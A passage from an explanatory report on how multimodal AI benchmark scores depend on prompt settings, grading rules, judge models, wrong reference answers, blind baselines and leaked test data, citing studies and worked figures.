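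Evaluators can instead run each model with its best settings, which measures what a skilled user can get out of it. The result then also depends on how much work went into finding those settings, and developers usually know their own model best. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested how prompts affect the scores of text embedding models, which turn passages into lists of numbers for search. One model rose from fifth place to third when it was given its best prompt and the others kept their defaults.

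Using the test questions to choose the best setting also inflates the score. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good prompts and reports the highest result. If chance variation has a standard deviation of σ, the best of 20 independent results is on average about 1.9σ too high. That is about 0.6 points if σ is 0.3 points, but more than 5 if σ is 3, which is possible on a test of about 200 questions. Developers can avoid this by using separate questions to choose the prompt.

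Many published comparisons mix the two approaches. *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough* (2025) takes rival models' scores from a public leaderboard and adapts the answer extraction to each model in its own tests. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) uses an internal harness for its text-only tests, arguing that public harnesses may miss correct answers because of how the answers are formatted. The MMMU score of 8.9% shows that this concern is reasonable, but the comparison is fair only if rival models get the same flexible extraction.

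Testers could publish two scores for each model, one under a common protocol and one with the developer's recommended settings. A buyer who saw a large gap between them would know that the model needs careful configuration. For small or sensitive tests, it would be even better to average scores over several reasonable prompts or marker styles, and Feng and colleagues recommend treating models as tied when their margins of error overlap substantially. The extra runs cost money, especially with long videos, but a random sample of a few hundred questions would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the 11 points between reasoning modes on MMLongBench-Doc.

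## How answers are graded

Two laboratories can get identical replies from a model and still publish different scores if they grade the replies differently. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) saved the replies of five open models to multiple-choice questions about images. Changing only what the scoring software does when it finds no clear answer moved one model's accuracy by 22 points.

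### One reply and three kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a rule that compares strings or numbers. Some benchmarks first use a language model to extract a short answer from the reply, then apply a rule. Others use a judge model to assess whether the whole reply means the same as the reference answer.

One question in MMLongBench-Doc asks for the percentage change in Amazon's return allowance from 2016 to 2017. The allowance fell from 156 to 62, so the answer is −60.3%. The original reference answer was 60.3%, without the minus sign, as Zhang (2026) found when preparing *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, a corrected edition. Suppose a model replies, "The allowance fell from 156 to 62, a decrease of 60.3%." Typical graders would mark this reply as follows:

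| Grader | Reference −60.3% | Reference 60.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Reply must equal the reference | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reply must contain the reference | Wrong | Right |
| Last number must be within 1% of the reference | Wrong | Right |
| Extractor writes "60.3%", then a number rule | Wrong | Right |
| Extractor writes "−60.3%", then a number rule | Right | Wrong |
| Judge model reads the whole reply | Right | Could go either way |

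The reply is correct, but only two of the six graders accept it when the reference is correct too.

### Rules for numbers and text

Scoring rules cost almost nothing to run and always give the same reply the same score, but whoever writes them has to anticipate every answer format. Zhang notes that MMLongBench-Doc's original scorer can reject 1358000 when the reference is 1,358,000. Six of the benchmark's questions cannot earn credit because the reference answer does not fit its own recorded format. In one of them, the answer is "21%" but the format is recorded as an integer.

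The usual rule for ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, accepts numbers within 5% of the reference answer. *ChartM³* (2025) points out that this rule rejects "5 meters" if the reference is "5", yet accepts any year from 1900 to 2100 if the reference is 2000. A successor to ChartQA, *ChartQAPro* (2025), requires exact years but keeps the 5% margin for other numbers. The choice of margin can greatly affect scores. In *ChartAgent* (2025), the small model Phi-3 Vision scored 35.4% on another chart benchmark with the strictest margin and 58.4% with the widest.

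Wording is even harder to anticipate. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues discovered this by accident in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), a study of questions about recordings. A mistake in their software meant that one set of answers was graded by string comparison alone, which rejected "thirty-two degrees Celsius" for "32 °C" and "oxygen therapy" for "oxygen supplementation". Regrading with a judge model raised accuracy by up to 30 points. The error had lowered scores more for a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B than for Qwen2-Audio, because the cascade reworded its answers more often.

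Similarity scores allow for small spelling differences, but they can mislead. *Synthetic Document Question Answering in Hungarian* (2025) reports training experiments in which ANLS, the edit-distance score used in OCRBench v2 and MMLongBench-Doc, kept rising while accuracy sometimes fell.

Answers that are lists need their own scoring rule. *MMLongBench*, a separate benchmark from MMLongBench-Doc, averages the scores of the items, so an answer with two of three items correct gets 0.67. MMLongBench-Doc's stricter rule may give the same answer zero.

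Containment rules, such as the one in OCRBench v2, check whether the correct answer appears in the reply, so they can wrongly give credit to a reply that lists several guesses. For the corrected edition of MMLongBench-Doc, Zhang uses a judge model and explicitly tells it to reject such lists.

Llabrés, Serra Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains*, tried to avoid these problems by controlling the answer format. Their prompt prescribes unit abbreviations, a date format and a label before the final answer. Numbers must match exactly, including the unit, and other text needs a similarity above 0.9. This threshold rejects "northwest" for "northeast", which MMLongBench-Doc's string rule accepts. A reply without a readable final answer counts as wrong. These rules make the score reproducible, but they penalise a model that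 reads the document correctly and ignores the formatting instructions.

### Missing letters and invented answers

Multiple-choice questions seem to avoid most of these difficulties only if the model names an option. Hasan and Lwowski ran the official scorers of eight benchmarks, including MMAD, which contains questions about photographs of industrial parts. Asked whether a part was defective, one model replied, "The object is a nail." MMAD's scorer picks the option spelled most like the reply. Here that happened to be "Yes", the expected answer, so the scorer marked the reply correct.

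Other scorers handle such replies differently. MMMU and ScienceQA pick an option at random, POPE assumes "yes", and MathVision marks the reply wrong. The VLMEvalKit harness can also pick at random after several failed attempts at extraction. These are the MMAD results for the two models that often failed to give a letter, although the prompt asked for one:

| Model | Replies without a clear letter | Accuracy if these count as wrong | Accuracy with the closest option |
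|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 44.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 52.2 | 74.1 |

The other three models always gave a letter, so their scores did not change.

Human readers then examined 110 of the unclear replies without seeing the correct answers. The models had committed to an option in only 23% of them, but the closest-option rule marked 72% as correct. Counting them all as wrong was also unfair, because 17% gave the correct answer in words.

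The closest-option rule can also lower a score. PMC-VQA, a benchmark of medical images, applies it to all replies, even those that clearly give an option letter. For Llama, the rule replaced a correctly read answer with a wrong one on 153 of 600 questions, and the official score was 19 points lower than the score from reading the letters directly.

Grading by the most probable letter instead of the written reply can also go wrong. On OmniMedVQA, another medical benchmark, the most probable letter was A for 459 of 600 questions, although A was correct only 29% of the time. Llama scored 40.3 with this method and 56.5 with the closest-option rule.

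Reasoning models usually end with a clear letter, but they may discuss several options first. Of MMAD's 13 scoring scripts, 11 take the last letter in the reply as the answer and two take the first. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scores 78.4 with the last letter and 68.9 with the first. The last letter is the better choice here because it matched the model's stated answer in every reply that Hasan and Lwowski could check.

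Audio tests have the same problem. In *VocalGrad* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash gave exactly the requested word in 83.9% of its replies, and a looser rule could extract an answer from 99.1%. One unusable reply said that the clip was too short to tell whether the distortion "increases or decreases". A careless search for either word would count this refusal as an answer. Looser rules can still work well. In *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), none of Audio-Flamingo-3's 1,319 replies to one test followed the requested format, but a search for the last valid letter recovered every answer.

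A language model can extract answers from more varied replies. MathVista uses one before applying a closest-option rule, and in Hasan and Lwowski's tests this reduced the rule's effect from 10 points to 0.9. But when Ma and colleagues examined 72 of GPT-4o's errors on MMLongBench-Doc, they attributed 10% to the extractor. An extractor might also complete an unfinished calculation, which would credit the tested model with an answer it never gave. A tester can check for this by searching the replies for the extracted answers.

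### Agreement between judges and people

Judge models agree closely with people when they only have to compare a reply with a short reference answer. Besides the two studies of image and audio questions above, *DocScope* (2026) and *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tested this on long documents:

| Study | Replies checked | Judge | Agreement with people |
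|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Lwowski | 130, about industrial photographs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% |
| *DocScope* | 150, about long documents | Qwen3.6-Plus | 97.3% |
| *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* | A sample, about long documents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3% |
| Nesterenko and colleagues | 93, about recordings | Qwen3-8B | 95% |

Hasan and Lwowski's judge had a slightly different task, which was to identify the option that the model had chosen.

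High agreement doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make more errors on one model's replies than on another's. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, *r* the share of correct replies that the judge rejects, and *w* the share of wrong replies that it accepts. The measured accuracy is

*m* = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*.

Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 60%, and the judge accepts 2% of each model's wrong replies. If it rejects 2% of the first model's correct replies and 8% of the second's, the models score 59.6% and 56.0%. This 3.6-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, even though it agrees with people on 98% of the first model's replies and 94% of the second's.

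Judges are less reliable when they have to give marks or assess many separate claims. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), the image judge LLaVA-Critic-7B gave the same mark as humans on 30.2% of 400 ChartQA items and came within one mark on 73.2%. In *LF-VideoQA* (2026), three judges decided whether long answers about films asserted, contradicted or omitted specific claims. Cohen's kappa was between 0.71 and 0.78 for each pair of judges, compared with 0.96 between judge and human in Hasan and Lwowski's study. VoiceBench's 1-to-5 marks for open replies therefore need more checking than its right-or-wrong verdicts.

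### Preferences for length, style and related models

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own captions when they act as judges. Twelve models each wrote captions for 4,500 images, then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for reference and once without. A model may rate its own captions highly because they are good, so the team adjusted for how strict each judge was and how highly the judges overall scored each model's captions. All 12 models still favoured their own captions after this adjustment. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured other models in the LLaVA family.

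The adjusted scale shows the direction of the bias but not how many points it would change a leaderboard score by. Such preferences probably affect grading less when the judge has a short reference answer than when it grades an image caption. VoiceBench's open replies are more like captions, and its judge, GPT-4o-mini, comes from the same company as some of the systems it grades. Regrading those replies with another company's model would show whether this affects the scores.

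A weak judge model can reward an answer's style even when the answer has no useful content. In *Beyond Raw Videos*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) answered every question with the same apology, which refused to describe the video. GPT-3.5 gave the apology 4.4 out of 5 for correctness, higher than the 3.6 it gave GPT-4V's real answers. GPT-4 gave the apology 0.02.

Earlier studies found that judges tend to prefer long replies, but judges can also mark them down. Xu and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 deduct marks for details that the reference answer didn't include. Changing the judge's instructions doesn't always help. When Nesterenko and colleagues told a judge not to reward wordy answers, its agreement with people fell from 92% to 89%.

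### Replacing or retiring a judge

Changing the judge model can change every score on a leaderboard. *StreamClarify* (2026) gave the same answers to 302 video questions to three judges. Accuracy was 20.5% with GPT-5 as the judge, 22.5% with Qwen3-14B and 29.1% with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The improvement from the method under test was more stable, at 10.6, 8.3 and 8.0 points respectively. Scores are therefore much safer to compare when they come from the same judge.

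Different versions of a judge model from the same company can also grade the same replies differently. *Omni-Persona* (2026) replaced its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with GPT-5.6-sol and regraded the replies of 11 omni-modal models. The two judges agreed on 80.6% to 92.1% of the verdicts, depending on which model was being graded. The main ranking stayed similar, but a second ranking, based only on answerable questions, changed more.

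If a provider retires a closed judge, nobody can use it to grade new models. Leaderboard maintainers then have to regrade all the old replies with another judge or accept scores that are not comparable. If they didn't save the replies, they have to rerun every model, some of which may no longer be available. A provider can also change a judge without changing its name. *TOGA* (2025), a study of video questions, added an open judge for this reason.

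### Regrading that changed the order of models

The largest change in Hasan and Lwowski's study came from correcting how ScienceQA's scorer handled brackets. The scorer recognises "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." It failed to read 507 of Llama's replies, 460 of which used the bracketed form, and chose random options instead. Accepting both forms raised Llama's score from 44.8 to 74.3 and moved it from last place to fourth among the five models. A different prompt might have avoided the problem, and reading a few of the replies would have revealed it.

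In the study by Xu and colleagues, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two video models on understanding the timing of events. GPT-4V scored 3.4 and LLaMA-VID 2.5 when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but 1.6 and 1.9 when GPT-4 was. GPT-4V often refused to answer, so it probably benefited from GPT-3.5's lenient scoring of apologies.

The broadest evidence comes from text models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) graded the replies of 36 models to 15 benchmarks with pattern matching and a judge model. On multiple-choice questions, pattern matching ranked Qwen-3 32B almost 18 places lower than the judge did and lowered its measured accuracy by 23.8 points. The pattern-matching program nearly always found the final answer, but the text it found did not exactly match the reference. The judge agreed with people on 97.5% of the replies that people checked. *EuroLLM-22B*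 (2026) reports a similar case on MMLU, where pattern matching put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B, but a judge model and people both put Qwen ahead.

Official corrections can also change a ranking. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined τ²-bench, which tests models on customer-service tasks. On the banking tasks, a new version of the grading code reversed the order of four of the 136 possible pairs of the 17 systems and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

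But regrading often leaves the rankings almost unchanged. Hasan and Lwowski found no reliable change in rank when they changed only how they handled unreadable replies. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved the extraction of Korean answers and found nearly the same rankings. Regrading seems to matter most when scores are close or when one model writes its answers in an unusual format.

### Wrong reference answers

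Even a perfect grader gives the wrong result if the reference answer is wrong. Zhang, who works at PageIndex, changed 106 of MMLongBench-Doc's 1,082 annotations. In 26 cases the recorded answer was wrong, in 14 a question marked unanswerable had an answer in the document, and in two a question marked answerable had none. A model that answered everything correctly would lose almost four percentage points on these 42 questions alone. A weak model would lose much less, because it would have failed most of them anyway. Wrong reference answers therefore make the best models look more alike than they are.

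The reference answers also didn't distinguish consistently between "0" and "Not answerable". Among the questions beginning with "how many", 14 about absent things had the answer "0" and 56 had "Not answerable". Zhang now accepts either answer if the document contains the place to look but not the thing itself, as when a question asks how many bicycles are in a street photograph that has none. If the question is about a figure that does not exist, the model still has to decline to answer.

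Zhang looked for errors only in questions that one document system had answered confidently without earning credit, so the search would have missed any error that the system shared with the reference answer. The corrections may therefore favour that system. Measuring the overall error rate would require checking a random sample, so it can't be inferred from Zhang's 106 changes or Veselka's 251.

### Remedies and their costs

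Publishing the replies is the most useful remedy, because anyone can then regrade them. Storing them costs little, but replies to a private test set can reveal its questions, so the test's makers may have to restrict access to a few auditors. Hasan and Lwowski also recommend reporting how often the scorer failed to find an answer, along with scores under two rules. Testers can calculate both from replies they already have.

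Using an open judge model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt prevents unannounced changes in grading. In tests by Nesterenko and colleagues, Qwen3-8B took 1.09 seconds per reply, so it could grade all of MMLongBench-Doc in about 20 minutes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a much smaller grader that takes about 0.2 seconds on a laptop processor. Its grades matched those of their reference judge on 98.5% of MMLU replies, but on only 88% to 91% of replies to reading tasks. However, a fixed judge keeps making the same mistakes, and developers can learn which kinds of replies it scores highly.

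Having people check a sample of the judge's decisions reveals such mistakes. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that this takes about one person-day per benchmark. The sample should include replies the judge accepted as well as those it rejected, because otherwise errors that favour a model will be missed. Human raters also disagree with each other, especially about which of two replies is better. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two models less than about 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of swapping ranks when different people did the rating.

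Multiple choice avoids most of the cost of judges and human checks, provided the scorer can find the chosen letter. But it allows guessing and tends to give higher scores. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that text models scored higher on multiple-choice questions than when they wrote their own answers to the same questions. Some models also changed rank when the options were removed, and Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-32B fell considerably on one benchmark.

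## Correct answers without the evidence, from guessable questions and leaked tests

Even with perfect grading, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the image, recording or video. One WorldSense question has four options for the swimmer David Popovici's time at the previous 100-metre world championship, so a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. A model trained on sports news can choose 47.56 seconds without the video, which is why Hu and colleagues list the question as a shortcut. A model trained on the question and its answer can choose the same option from memory.

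### Chance, clues and memory

The blind baseline is the score a model gets from the question text alone, without the image, audio or video. If each question has four options, a blind baseline well above 25% can't be explained by luck alone, but the score doesn't show whether the model used clues in the question and general knowledge or remembered the test.

Let *k* be the share of questions that a model can answer from clues or knowledge, and *m* the share of other questions whose answers it remembers. If it guesses the rest at random, its blind score is

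*b* = *k* + *m* + (1 − *k* − *m*)/4.

A blind score of 40% means that *k* and *m* add up to 20%. The model may have worked out a fifth of the answers from clues, memorised a fifth, or done some of each. Only new questions of the same kind can distinguish these cases. Without the images, a model that relied on clues would still score 40% on the new questions, while one that relied on memory would fall to 25%.

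Repeating the blind test helps to identify luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual tasks, reports a score of 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. In three blind attempts, the model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time. A score of 6.6% is about 34 passes per attempt. If these all came from random guesses on questions with two possible answers, there would be about 69 such questions, and the model would pass about 60 of them at least once and nine every time. The observed results are less consistent than these random guesses would be, so luck explains them well.

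Some clues are hard for a question writer to notice. In one task, the model had to name the process that created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing". Without the image, it correctly suggested a flash flood or mudflow, then cited uprooted trees and exposed roots as visual evidence.

### MMStar and the first measure of leakage

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) made blind testing, in which models answer questions without seeing the images, a central concern for multimodal benchmarks. The team gave 22 text-only language models the questions from six image benchmarks. Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% without images on MMMU, a benchmark of illustrated exam questions, compared with 22.1% for random guessing. Some questions needed only general knowledge, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?", and others contained their own answer,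 such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?"

On 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, a school science benchmark, at least six of eight large language models answered correctly. If the models guessed independently and at random among four options, this would happen on only 0.4% of questions.

The team also proposed two measures for a multimodal model. Multi-modal gain (MG) is the improvement from adding the image. Multi-modal leakage (ML) compares the model's blind score with that of the language model it was built from:

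MG = *S*ᵥ − *S*_wv

ML = max(0, *S*_wv − *S*ₜ)

Here *S*ᵥ is the model's score with images, *S*_wv is its score without them, and *S*ₜ is the score of the original language model. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% on MMMU with images and 43.6% without. Mixtral, the language model it was built on, scored 25.7%. The gain is 1.2 points (44.8 − 43.6) and the leakage is 17.9 points (43.6 − 25.7).

However, much of this "leakage" may have nothing to do with leaked data. A language model that refuses to answer questions about a missing image, or answers in the wrong format, has a low *S*ₜ. The team also tested the language models after showing them two worked examples, which made refusals and format errors less common. The last two columns below recalculate the leakage with each result:

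| Multimodal model and benchmark | Its blind score | Language model, no examples | Language model, two examples | Leakage, no examples | Leakage, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx-X-MoE, MMMU | 43.6 | 25.7 | 35.1 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| Monkey-Chat, SEED | 36.1 | 7.6 | 32.6 | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4V, SEED | 28.4 | 10.1 | 26.8 | 18.3 | 1.6 |

The remaining differences could come from leaked questions, but multimodal training also teaches models new facts and gives them practice with similar questions.

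Multi-modal gain can also mislead. A model that scores 80% with images and 40% without has a gain of 40 points. A model that scores 70% with images and 25% without has a gain of 45 points, although it answers fewer questions correctly.

To build a cleaner test, the team started with 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks and kept those that at most two of eight language models could answer without the image. This left 11,607, from which three experts chose the 1,500 questions of MMStar. The filter would also remove about a third of sound questions by chance, because if eight models guess independently among four options, three or more will be right on 32% of questions. This did little harm because the pool was so large.

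The 22 language models scored at most 26.4% on MMStar, close to the chance level of 24.6%. Yet Monkey-Chat has a leakage score of 17.6 there, the highest of the 16 multimodal models. That score is the difference between Monkey-Chat's 24.8% without images, which is about chance, and the 7.2% its underlying language model scored. The difference arises because the language model failed to give usable answers while Monkey-Chat guessed, so it isn't evidence of leakage.

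### Training a text-only model on the test

An ordinary blind test shows what a model can already answer without the image, but not how much it could improve by learning the test's patterns. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that benchmark makers measure this before release. Their method is to split a test into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has served as the test. The model never trains on the questions it has to answer, so it can improve only by learning patterns that the questions share.

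The table shows results for Qwen2-7B, a small language model. Its scores are mostly the average probability it gave to the correct option, so they can't be compared with GPT-4o's blind accuracy in the last column. The gains were calculated from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and objects in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 34.0, multiple choice only |
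| CV-Bench (basic visual skills) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The two benchmarks with large gains use question templates, which make regular patterns more likely. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the answer in none of the 42 that include one.

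On MMMU, Qwen2-7B learned little, but GPT-4o answered more than half of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mainly to knowledge from pre-training. That is plausible for exam questions, but their method can't rule out that GPT-4o had also seen some of the questions before.

A developer can exploit such patterns without access to the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but were about different rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it, so most of the improvement did not require the video.

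The full procedure took 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, so most benchmark makers could run it. But a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed, so a low gain doesn't prove that a test's questions can't be guessed.

### Recent models without the image or sound

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks, including Video-MME, with the images and video frames removed. The models were not told about the removal, and they often described pictures that did not exist. On average, they kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy.

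This way of reporting the result overstates the problem, because random guessing alone preserves part of the score. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Correcting for lucky guesses, with four options per question, lowers the two scores to 68.0% and 30.6%, and the share kept to 45%. That is still a large share, especially since MMMU-Pro excludes the MMMU questions that earlier text-only models could answer.

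The average also hides large differences between models. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. Asadi and colleagues state that every model they tested scored more without images than it gained from adding them. These figures contradict that claim, unless the experiments used different settings.

The wording of a blind test also affects its results. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if it had an image. A simpler explanation is that the instruction made it more cautious. Either way, telling a model that the image is missing can make a blind test underestimate how many questions the model can answer without it. Mentioning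 the benchmark's name raised accuracy, perhaps because the model was familiar with the benchmark's style or remembered its questions.

In one experiment, researchers trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions it beat all the leading multimodal models tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The underlying language model was released a year before the benchmark, so the score is unlikely to come from having seen the test. The result shows that ReXVQA's text contains enough clues for a high score without any X-rays. It is weak evidence about radiologists' skill, because only the model had practised on more than half a million of the benchmark's questions.

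Audio tests have similar weaknesses. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models kept 60% to 72% of their scores on three benchmarks without any audio. Of the questions that did need audio, only 3.0% to 4.2% needed the complete clip. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) reports that text-only models outscored Qwen-Audio-Chat, which received the recordings, on MMAU and MMAR.

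For long video, *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) reports a "blind gap" of roughly 14 to 22 points on LongVideoBench, Video-MME and MLVU. GPT-4o's blind score of 46.6% on Video-MME, 21.6 points above chance, is in the same range.

The benchmarks in NVIDIA's claim differ in how much a blind test can reveal. In VoiceBench the recording contains the question, so removing the sound leaves nothing to answer. Transcription tasks in OCRBench v2 are hard to guess without the image. WorldSense and Daily-Omni are easier to guess because their questions are multiple-choice, and text-only runs by Hu and colleagues suggest that Daily-Omni is the easier of the two to answer blind.

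### Leaked questions, answers and source material

The effect of contamination depends on what has leaked. A model trained on the questions alone learns the test's subjects and wording. The harm can be greater if someone has another model answer the questions and adds those answers to the training data. A model trained on the questions together with their reference answers can memorise the pairs. Training on only the test's videos or documents can help a model by exposing it to their contents, but it still has to answer new questions about them.

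Test questions may leak into a model's training data long before the model learns to process images. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes test questions in the text used to pre-train a language model from questions and images in later multimodal training. A developer who builds on someone else's language model can inherit a leak without knowing it. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites Meta's LLaMA-2 report, which found contamination in more than 16% of the questions in the text benchmark MMLU.

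Song and colleagues measured how much a leak can raise a score. They trained several versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small image model, and tested them on ScienceQA:

| Added to the training data | ScienceQA test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.4 |
| 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training set | 64.3 |
| 1,340 questions from its test set | 69.4 to 71.5 |

Training on other questions from the same benchmark raised scores about a third as much as training on the test itself. Using a published training set is legitimate, but doing so makes it harder to interpret comparisons with models that didn't.

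This matters for the benchmarks in NVIDIA's claim because they share sources with one another and with common training data. WorldSense and Daily-Omni both draw from FineVideo, a public collection of YouTube videos. Daily-Omni also takes some videos from Video-MME, and OCRBench v2 reuses material from 81 public datasets.

Shared sources do not prove that any test question leaked. WorldSense and Daily-Omni may use different FineVideo clips, and both teams wrote new questions. A developer could also have trained on FineVideo but left out the test clips.

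Because of the overlap, searching the training data for the test questions is not enough to rule out leakage. A model may have trained on a test video together with its transcript or a description, which could let it answer some questions without understanding the clip. The overlap also makes the two benchmarks less independent. A model trained on FineVideo may have an advantage on both, so leading both leaderboards is weaker evidence of general ability than leading two tests with unrelated videos.

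A developer can check this by matching video identifiers between the training data and the benchmark, then scoring questions about videos in the training data separately from the rest. Testing a second model that did not train on any of these videos would show whether one group of questions is easier.

Outsiders checking for leaked tests usually have to rely on published lists of training datasets, which can be hard to trace. For example, Phi-3-Vision trained on FLD-5B, which draws partly on Open Images, and Open Images also supplied the pictures for the captioning benchmark NoCaps. Song and colleagues therefore record a potential overlap, although nobody has shown that the same pictures appear in both FLD-5B and NoCaps.

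### Detecting memory from a model's answers

Researchers who can't see a model's training data look for signs of memorisation in its behaviour. The main approach is to change questions in ways that shouldn't make them harder and see whether accuracy falls.

**Shuffled options.** Song and colleagues ask each multiple-choice question in its original order, then shuffle the options so that the correct answer moves. Their main measure is the change in accuracy:

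Δ = accuracy after shuffling − accuracy before.

The LLaVA model without leaked questions rose from 61.4% to 61.5%. Three versions trained on the ScienceQA test set lost between 2.1 and 3.4 points. The team used these results to define a drop of at least 0.2 points as minor leakage and one of at least 2.9 points as severe.

The cut-off for minor leakage is far too sensitive. Shuffling turned 99 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's correct answers on MMStar into wrong ones and 97 wrong answers into correct ones, a net loss of two questions out of 1,000, or 0.2 points. With that many changes, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is about 1.4 points, much larger than the drop.

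Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell the most, from 70.3% to 65.0% on 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training set. The drop is nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a preference for certain answer positions could still explain it. On MMStar, shuffling changed 15.9% of Claude's answers from right to wrong but left its overall score almost the same.

The test can also miss contamination when a model is known to have trained on the questions. InternVL2-8B's published training data includes ScienceQA, yet the model scored 94.1% on the ScienceQA training questions before the answer options were shuffled and 93.9% after. If a model has learned to recognise the correct option by its content, moving that option won't lower its score. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss contamination when a model generalises well enough to answer the changed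 questions.

To test whether a model had memorized image captions, the team reworded each caption by translating it into Chinese and back into English. They then hid a key word in both versions and asked the model to fill it in, using the image. A model that has memorized the original should do worse on the reworded caption. LLaVA's score fell by 0.9 points when it had not been trained on the captions, and by 3.4 to 6.1 points when it had.

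But the reworded caption may also be less natural, or its hidden word may be harder to guess. On Vintage, a recent dataset included for contrast with older benchmarks, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 5.3 points and Phi-3-Vision lost 5.7, both of which count as severe leakage under the team's cut-offs. Either these models had already trained on Vintage or the method sometimes gives false alarms.

Song and colleagues also asked language models MMStar questions without the images and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. LLaMA2-7B declined to answer 238 of 1,000 questions, and its accuracy fell from 44.8% to 25.6%. The team interprets the remaining correct answers as a sign of leaked questions. This is weak evidence of a leak, because the model got only 33.6% of the 762 questions it attempted right, which is not far above chance. The 44.8% figure is also odd, because the MMStar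 team had measured only 23.8% for the same model.

**Altered images.** In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) change the picture so that a different option becomes correct. For example, a speed limit sign that reads 35 is changed to read 45. GPT-4o writes a detailed description that fits the new answer, and an image generator produces the picture while keeping the original outlines. People then discard any picture without one clear answer.

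The new pictures are often easier to read, so an uncontaminated model should do at least as well on them. A model that has memorised the old answers should do worse. These are some of the results:

| Model and benchmark | Original images | Altered images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMStar, clean | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
| The same, trained on the test three times | 54.3 | 38.2 | −16.2 |
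| Qwen2-VL-7B, MMStar, clean | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| The same, trained on the test three times | 99.0 | 56.0 | −43.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, RealWorldQA, clean | 52.1 | 56.4 | +4.3 |
| The same, with the test mixed into 665,000 training examples | 51.8 | 50.0 | −1.8 |

The method detected every contaminated model in the main experiments. It also worked when the models had trained on reworded questions, which a search for exact copies would miss. The older methods that Park and colleagues tried were less reliable. One, which replaces the wrong options with obviously irrelevant ones, missed every contaminated LLaVA model on MMStar. Others, based on the probability of the text, gave no clear signal.

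The evidence is much weaker in the last row of the table, which is the closest to an accidental leak. RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes, had 440 usable pictures, so a drop of 1.8 points represents only eight pictures. The leak also did not raise the original score. The method may therefore work best when contamination is severe enough to distort a ranking, which is also when detecting it matters most.

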